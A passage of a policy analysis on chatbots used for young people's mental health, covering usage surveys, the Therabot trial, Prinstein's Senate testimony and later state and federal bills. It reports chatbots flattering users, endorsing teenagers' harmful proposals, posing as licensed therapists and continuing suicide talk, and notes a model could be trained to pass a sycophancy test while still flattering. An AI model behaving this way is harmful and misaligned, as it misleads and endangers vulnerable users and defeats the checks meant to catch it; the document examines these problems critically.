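Prinstein acknowledged that he had seen no epidemiological data on chatbot therapy. He relied on accounts from college students, who told him that almost everyone they knew used AI for psychological support or to treat symptoms that seriously impaired their lives.

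Surveys find much lower figures, but they differ by more than a factor of ten. Dolan reported the lowest, 2.7% in England, from a study in *npj Mental Health Research*. Ryan McBain and colleagues, in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (2025), reported an American figure of 13.1%. Wei (2025) told a House subcommittee that surveys suggest 25% to 50% of people use such models for mental health. *Large Language Models as Mental Health Resources* (2025), by Tony Rousmaniere and colleagues, reports a survey figure near the top of that range.

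| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by Dolan | More than 24,000 students in England | Mental health support | 2.7% |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 | Advice or help when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| Reported by Horváth | Nearly 40,000 Canadian students | Emotional support or advice | More than 20% |
| Robb and Mann | American companion users aged 13 to 17 | Taking a serious matter to a companion instead of a person | About 33% |
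| Rousmaniere and colleagues | American adults with a mental health condition who already used AI | Mental health support | 48.7% |

Much of the difference between the surveys probably comes from how their questions were worded. A 14-year-old who asks ChatGPT what to do after an argument with a friend has sought advice while upset, but may not think of it as mental health support. The surveys also sampled different groups. Rousmaniere's team asked only people who had a condition and already used AI. Age matters too. McBain's team found that 22% of those aged 18 to 21 had sought such advice, well above the figure for the whole sample. Country may also matter, because English students can get free care from the National Health Service, though often after a wait, while many Americans must pay. None of these surveys tested that explanation.

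The November advisory gets one of these figures wrong. The panel says that 33% of teenagers would rather discuss something serious with an AI companion than with a person. In fact, 33% of companion users, or just under a quarter of all the teenagers surveyed, had at some point chosen a companion over a person for such a discussion, which doesn't mean they generally prefer to.

In a survey of nearly 3,000 British therapists by their professional association, BACP, 28% said clients had told them about unhelpful guidance from AI. But a therapist with one such client counts the same as a therapist with twenty, so the figure is weak evidence of how many clients use AI or how often it helps them.

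McBain's 13% is the best of these estimates for young Americans, because respondents reported their own behaviour and the sample was not limited to people who already used AI. The data are from early 2025, and the share has probably risen since. Even so, Prinstein's students were describing people they knew, in an age group that uses AI for this more than younger teenagers do.

### Can AI support help?

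The argument for AI support starts from the shortage of therapists. The Utah psychologist and AI entrepreneur S. Gabe Hatch told the New York Times that he can help at most 40 people a week in one-hour sessions. A chatbot costs little and is available at two in the morning. Some people find it easier to tell a machine things they would be ashamed to tell a person.

Hatch and colleagues gave 830 people written scenes of couples in therapy and asked them to compare replies from ChatGPT and from human clinicians. The participants rated ChatGPT's replies higher overall and described them as more empathic and culturally competent. This shows that a model can write a good reply to a written scene, but the participants were not patients, and the researchers did not measure whether the replies helped anyone get better.

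Much better evidence comes from a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built for mental health treatment. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Michael Heinz and colleagues recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a standard 27-point questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 without it. Participants with anxiety also improved more with Therabot than without it.

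That large benefit makes it hard to argue that AI cannot help people with depression. But a waiting list is an easy comparison, because people who get any attention tend to feel better than people who get none. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in, which nobody does for a teenager alone with ChatGPT. The trial enrolled no one under 18. The APA panel says that, across the research as a whole, the studies showing benefits tested purpose-built tools, not the general-purpose chatbots that most people use.

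Tests with fictional teenagers have been less encouraging. For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist in Boston, posed as troubled teenagers and asked ten therapy and companion bots to endorse six bad ideas, including dropping out of school, avoiding all human contact for a month and pursuing a relationship with an older teacher. The bots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, and none opposed all six ideas.

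In January 2026, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America published a test of five therapy characters on Character.AI. *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (Consumer Federation of America, 2026) reports that several encouraged negative attitudes to medical professionals and gave potentially harmful advice. Both groups campaign for regulation, five characters are a small sample, and newer models may do better than the ones in either test. Still, Clark's result is a direct reason for concern about minors, and the Therabot trial is reassuring only about adults under supervision.

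### What the two sides disagree about

Few people dispute that a chatbot should not be labelled a therapist. Character.AI tells users not to treat its characters as professionals, and even Hatch thinks a chatbot needs human supervision to conduct therapy. But an honest label would not have changed any of the answers in Clark's test, and a teenager can know that a bot has no licence and still take its advice.

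People disagree more about how much clinical evidence a product should need. Megan Garcia, whose son died after using Character.AI, wants chatbots to pass clinical trials and FDA oversight before anyone offers them as mental health tools. Hatch fears that regulation would slow innovation while patients go without care. Both have reason to object to the current rules. A company that claims to treat depression faces FDA oversight, while one that makes no such claim does not, even if millions of its users are depressed. Woebot, a scripted therapy chatbot with trials behind it, closed its app in June 2025, and its founder blamed the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorisation, which ChatGPT did not need. The APA panel wants regulators to look at how people use a product instead of what its maker says it is for, which would remove the incentive to avoid claiming to treat a condition.

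Even people who worry about the technology disagree about its use by minors. At the hearing, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media asked Congress to limit under-18s' access to companion chatbots. The APA has not asked for a general ban on young people using AI for support, and Vaile Wright, who leads its work on health care innovation, has said that it does not oppose chatbots as such. On present evidence, there is a good case for keeping minors away from unsupervised "therapists", but a much weaker one for stopping them from using a tested tool alongside a counsellor. The tool would still need to prove effective in trials with teenagers.

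### State laws

Several states have passed laws without waiting for Congress. Utah's, in force since May 2025, is the most permissive. It allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and it restricts selling users' health information and using their conversations for advertising.

Nevada went further in July 2025, barring companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental health care or offering one specifically programmed to do so. Violators face fines of up to $15,000.

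Illinois followed in August 2025 with a law that reserves therapy for licensed professionals and sets fines of up to $10,000. The law allows therapists to use AI for administration and, with the client's informed consent, for what it calls supplementary support (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. Pennsylvania legislators had proposed a similar bill by January 2026.

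California's law, in force since January 2026, comes closest to addressing the problem Prinstein described. It forbids AI products to use terms or phrases, in advertising or in the chatbot's messages, that imply a licensed human is providing the care. The state's licensing boards can enforce it. A bot that claims a Harvard degree and a licence would clearly break the law. It is less clear whether a bot that only calls itself a "therapist" would, and the boards or the courts would have to decide.

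These laws mostly cover products that offer therapy or claim professional status. A general-purpose chatbot that does neither is largely not covered, even when it answers a 15-year-old who writes that she can't stop crying.

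## What Prinstein asked senators to do, and the alternatives

In *Written Testimony of Mitchell J. Prinstein* (2025), Prinstein asked Congress for four groups of measures: guardrails for all chatbots, extra protection for young people, independent research and a federal privacy law. None of them would ban teenagers from using chatbots.

### The four groups of recommendations

The guardrails would bar companies from letting their chatbots pose as licensed psychologists, doctors or lawyers, or make up credentials. Companies would have to tell users clearly and persistently that they are talking to AI, and disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to check for bias and errors. In health care, mental health and the justice system, a qualified human would have to stay "in the loop".

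Human oversight could be the most expensive of these, depending on what it covers, which Prinstein doesn't specify. If it applies only to products sold for mental health, it leaves out ChatGPT, which many teenagers talk to about their problems. If it applies to any conversation about depression, companies would need clinicians on call for millions of users, or would have to make their chatbots refuse the subject.

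Prinstein wants independent experts to test any AI system that children might use for harm to psychological and social development before it is released. That would cover nearly every consumer chatbot. Testers could find out within weeks whether a bot encourages self-harm or claims to be human, but not whether it leaves people worse at friendship ten years later, so a product could pass and still do the damage he predicts.

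Companies would also have to make their products safe by default, with the strictest privacy settings on from the start, limits on features meant to keep people engaged, and tools for caregivers to set boundaries. Prinstein also wants Congress to pay for AI literacy lessons in schools.

The privacy law would bar companies from selling the personal data that minors give to AI systems, or using it commercially without approval. Victims of deepfakes would get a federal right to sue. A right to "mental privacy" would protect biometric and neural data, such as readings from a wearable sensor.

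On research, Congress would fund long-term independent studies and make companies share data with the scientists. Senator Chris Coons asked afterwards which studies mattered most. Prinstein (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Mitch Prinstein*, proposed five kinds:

- studies that follow children for many years and measure their social skills, relationships and mental health as adults
- research on whether AI toys disturb toddlers' attachment to caregivers or their sense of what is real
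- audits that give a model clinical cases differing only in the patient's race or gender, and compare its advice
- experiments on how adolescents handle a disagreement with a person and with an agreeable chatbot
- tests that give chatbots standard descriptions of psychological symptoms and check their "diagnoses"

Researchers would need anonymised conversations, access to models and training data, and a way to link chatbot use to health records with the user's consent. Anonymising conversations is hard because a girl's account of a fight at school can identify her even without her name. Torney (2025) pointed out in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney* that the major platforms' terms of service forbid much of the testing that outsiders do, an obstacle Prinstein left out. OpenAI's terms, for example, prohibited "unsolicited safety testing". Legal protection for good-faith testers would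 cost little and could produce results long before a ten-year study does.

At the hearing, Senator Katie Britt asked each witness for the one thing they most wanted from companies or Congress. Prinstein named four: frequent reminders that AI is not human, no chatbots calling themselves therapists, no using or selling children's data, and a decision on "who is liable when AI causes harm". His written recommendations do not address liability, apart from the right to sue over deepfakes. His oral list omitted independent testing and limits on persuasive design, the measures that would change the products most.

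### From research to redesign

Prinstein's main complaint about chatbots is that they agree with teenagers too much, but he gives three different remedies for it. An appendix to his written testimony pairs each harm with a policy, and it lists only funding for long-term research for "frictionless" and sycophantic relationships. In the main text, he asks for limits on "manipulative or persuasive design features" but does not name agreement as one of them. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether developers should change the algorithm that affirms users' biases, Prinstein replied that they "absolutely must be required to".

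Congress could do all three, but Prinstein offered Booker no new evidence for the stronger demand. He told Booker, as though it were known, that agreeable chatbots weaken adolescents' ability to handle conflict, but the experiment he suggested to Coons would test whether they do. He told Senator Adam Schiff that long-term studies were the only way to move from "theory-based predictions" to hard evidence.

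There is still a reasonable case for acting first. Even if Prinstein turned out to be wrong, a somewhat less flattering chatbot is unlikely to do much harm. Companies can also make the change, as OpenAI showed in April 2025 when it withdrew a ChatGPT update for flattering users too much.

The rule would be hard to write because regulators would need a way to measure excessive agreement. A company might train its model to pass the test while the model still flattered users in ways the test missed. More disagreement also isn't always better. A chatbot that doubts a 13-year-old who says her classmates are bullying her could do more harm than one that believes her.

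### Warning signs and monitoring

Schiff asked what should worry parents. Prinstein listed four signs that a child relies too much on chatbots:

- withdrawal from friends, family and social hobbies
- a preference for the chatbot, especially after ordinary quarrels
- growing trouble with empathy, compromise or conflict
- more loneliness or distress despite heavy use

Prinstein told Senator Durbin at the hearing that any sudden change in mood or behaviour was a reason to see a licensed professional. This is sensible advice, and all three parents who testified had seen their sons withdraw. But most of the signs would also fit depression or bullying, and he cites no study of how reliably they indicate a problem with chatbots.

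Prinstein also wants chatbots to detect signs of trouble. Developers could track hours-long sessions, late-night use, repeated requests for reassurance and persistent distress. This is in tension with his objection that companies record teenagers' fears to build a "permanent psychological profile" of them. Companies can measure hours of use without reading messages, but they have to analyse what teenagers write to detect distress.

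He proposes giving parents only high-level summaries, such as a notice that use was well above average that week. The child would get suggestions to take a break or see someone offline, and a user in acute crisis would get direct links to services staffed by people.

With the summaries, parents wouldn't see a child's secrets, but the company still would. The privacy law Prinstein proposes could solve much of this problem if it let companies use the analysis only for safety and required them to delete it soon afterwards. He doesn't connect the law to the summaries, and without that connection his two demands conflict.

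Links to crisis services are also a weak response to the cases the senators had just heard about. Senator Amy Klobuchar pointed out that ChatGPT had referred Adam Raine to a suicide hotline several times but kept talking about suicide when he ignored the referrals. Prinstein went further in his answer to Booker, asking for a qualified human to review high-risk situations and respond. Torney also wanted parents to be alerted when a child discusses self-harm.

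OpenAI introduced something similar in late September 2025. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can get an alert if human reviewers see signs of acute distress, but they can't read the conversations. This is better for a suicidal teenager than a summary of weekly use, but it could be worse for a child who is afraid of a parent, so any such system needs another adult to contact.

### Age limits, lawsuits and parental controls

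Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media gave Britt a shorter answer than Prinstein did: "Robust age assurance and no AI companions for minors." *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025) counts ChatGPT as a companion when people use it for emotional support, so his limit would apply to those conversations as well as to apps like Character.AI. Megan Garcia went further and wanted age verification to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots.

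Prinstein's approach would let a 15-year-old keep using a chatbot with safer settings. That fits the evidence better, since much teenage use is harmless or helpful and the case against companions is still incomplete. But a company can't apply special settings to minors unless it knows which users are minors, and Prinstein doesn't say in his recommendations how it would find out. It could ask for identification, estimate ages from behaviour, or give everyone the protected version. Each option would reduce privacy or adults' freedom, a tradeoff that is at least plain in Torney's proposal.

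Senators Hawley and Durbin put more faith in lawsuits. Durbin compared chatbots to tobacco and said of the companies, "if you put a price on this conduct, it'll change". Hawley said that companies always claimed it was hard to rewrite an algorithm, but that opening the courthouse door was not hard. Lawsuits would spare Congress from having to define excessive flattery in advance, because a jury can look at what a particular product did. But they come after someone has suffered, and a settlement may set no precedent.

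They also require a family to get into court. Jane Doe testified that Character.AI had forced her into private arbitration, and that the company had argued that a contract her son accepted at 15 capped its liability at $100. Booker asked both expert witnesses whether Congress should ban forced arbitration in cases involving AI and minors. Torney said yes. Prinstein said the question was outside his expertise, which was fair for a psychologist, although he had asked Congress to settle who is liable.

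Others would rely more on families and schools. Klobuchar said the president's technology adviser had told another committee that teaching young people AI's limits was more important. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues for parental controls, transparency, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. She considers age verification and blanket bans ineffective ideas carried over from social media, and warns against cutting children off from useful tools. Technology companies partly fund her employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation.

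Prinstein replies that sycophancy "is not a feature that a parent can simply turn off". Parental controls had not protected Doe's son. They may work better in other families, but Prinstein is right that they don't change what a chatbot writes once a child is using it. Ambrose's targeted safeguards could, so Prinstein and Ambrose disagree less than their language suggests. They differ mainly over whether Congress should wait for a documented harm before acting.

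Civil liberties and privacy groups object to some of the remedies. To check ages, a service may have to collect identity documents or face scans from everyone, including adults who want to ask a private question. That would conflict with Prinstein's goal of reducing the personal data companies have.

### Functions and content

The US Constitution's First Amendment limits the government's power to regulate speech, and Garcia told the senators that Character.AI had used it as a defence. Before anyone raised this objection with him, Prinstein accepted that content on social media and AI "might be protected", but said the problem was the products' functions. He meant likes, notifications and beauty filters on social media, and the AI programming that keeps children engaged and tricks them into thinking a bot is human.

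In May 2025 the federal judge in Garcia's case accepted part of this distinction. She declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she let product-liability claims go ahead where they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The case later settled, so an appeals court is unlikely to review her ruling.

Social media cases show that the distinction between function and content can be unstable. Likes were the first "function" Prinstein named. A week before the hearing, a federal appeals court left most of a California law on addictive feeds in place for the time being, but it blocked a rule about hiding the number of likes from minors because it considered that a restriction on content.

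The distinction works reasonably well for notifications, break reminders and false claims to be human, but badly for sycophancy, because flattery consists of what the chatbot writes. A law that made a chatbot disagree more often would be at least partly a law about content. Prinstein's argument therefore gives the least protection to the change he urged most strongly to Booker. Disclosure rules are legally safer, since courts often let governments require businesses to state plain facts.

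### What has happened since the hearing

Several bills in Congress would meet some of Prinstein's requests, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026. The GUARD Act goes furthest on AI companions, which it would ban for minors. It would also punish companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves, and it would require all chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor professionals. Hawley is the bill's main sponsor, and Britt, who asked for the oral list, is also a sponsor. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, as Hawley's office announced in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

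The disclosure rule matches two of the four items Prinstein gave Britt, while the ban is closer to Torney's position. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that civil liberties and privacy groups considered the bill's language too broad. As of early May, the full Senate had not scheduled a vote, according to PYMNTS's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026).

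Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act later in the month of the hearing. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over the harm they cause. The bill comes closest to addressing Prinstein's question about liability.

The two chambers also disagree about a wider package on children's online safety. The House passed its KIDS Act 267 to 117 in June 2026. The bill would make chatbots disclose that they are AI, but it leaves out the "duty of care" in the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). That duty would make platforms put children's safety first when they design products, which is much closer to what Prinstein means by safe by default. A Senate committee unanimously approved the Senate's version on 5 August (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's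 Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026).

Newer bills address other parts of his case. In June, Schiff and Senator John Curtis introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which covers chatbot safety, privacy and parents' powers, and responds to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). A July bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic exchanges with children (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)).

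States have moved faster than Congress. California's companion chatbot law, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. When operators know that users are minors, they must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is AI and that they should take a break. Operators must also take steps to keep sexually explicit material from minors. People injured by a violation can sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, sponsored by Common Sense Media, because he feared it would effectively ban minors from using the chatbots.

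New York already required companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. In June 2026 its legislature passed a bill to bar companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation (Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026)).

By Ambrose's count, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology firms were seeking wording in these bills that would exempt some of their key products. A Senate draft described by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws. When Klobuchar asked the witnesses whether anyone thought it was a good idea to stop states from regulating AI, none said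 yes.

The Federal Trade Commission's study of companion chatbots could supply some of the information Prinstein wants. Torney cautioned that the study would not necessarily lead to enforcement and urged the agency to publish the results.

Companies have changed their products for minors, mostly under pressure from lawsuits and regulators. Character.AI banned open-ended chats for under-18s, and Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 while it worked on parental controls. That month, OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from how they use their accounts and giving the teenage version to anyone it believes may be under 18. This is the kind of safe default Prinstein asked for, but it requires OpenAI to profile adults as well. Because the change is voluntary, the company could also withdraw it at any time.

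Requests for labels and warnings have advanced much further than requests to open companies to outside testing or limit what they do with data.

| Prinstein's request | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No posing as licensed professionals | Law in California and some other states; part of the GUARD Act |
| Persistent disclosure of AI | Law in California and New York for companions; part of the GUARD and KIDS Acts |
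| Human oversight in high-stakes uses | Illinois requires it for therapy; no general federal rule |
| Independent testing before release | No federal requirement |
| Safe-by-default settings | Voluntary company changes; the Senate's duty of care is pending |
| AI literacy | A presidential order from April 2025 promotes AI education, without the role Prinstein wants for psychologists |
| Research with company data | Coons's data-access bill for social media, which the APA supports, has not passed |
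| No sale of minors' data | Existing federal law requires parental consent, and only for under-13s |
| Rights over one's likeness | A 2025 federal law covers sexual deepfakes but gives victims no new right to sue |
| "Mental privacy" | Colorado and California protect neural data; no federal law |
| Clear liability | California lets injured users sue; the AI LEAD Act is pending |

The request on likenesses may advance further. In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill that would make platforms remove deepfake images of people who had not licensed them, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The bill would cover adults as well as children, and would not be limited to sexual images.
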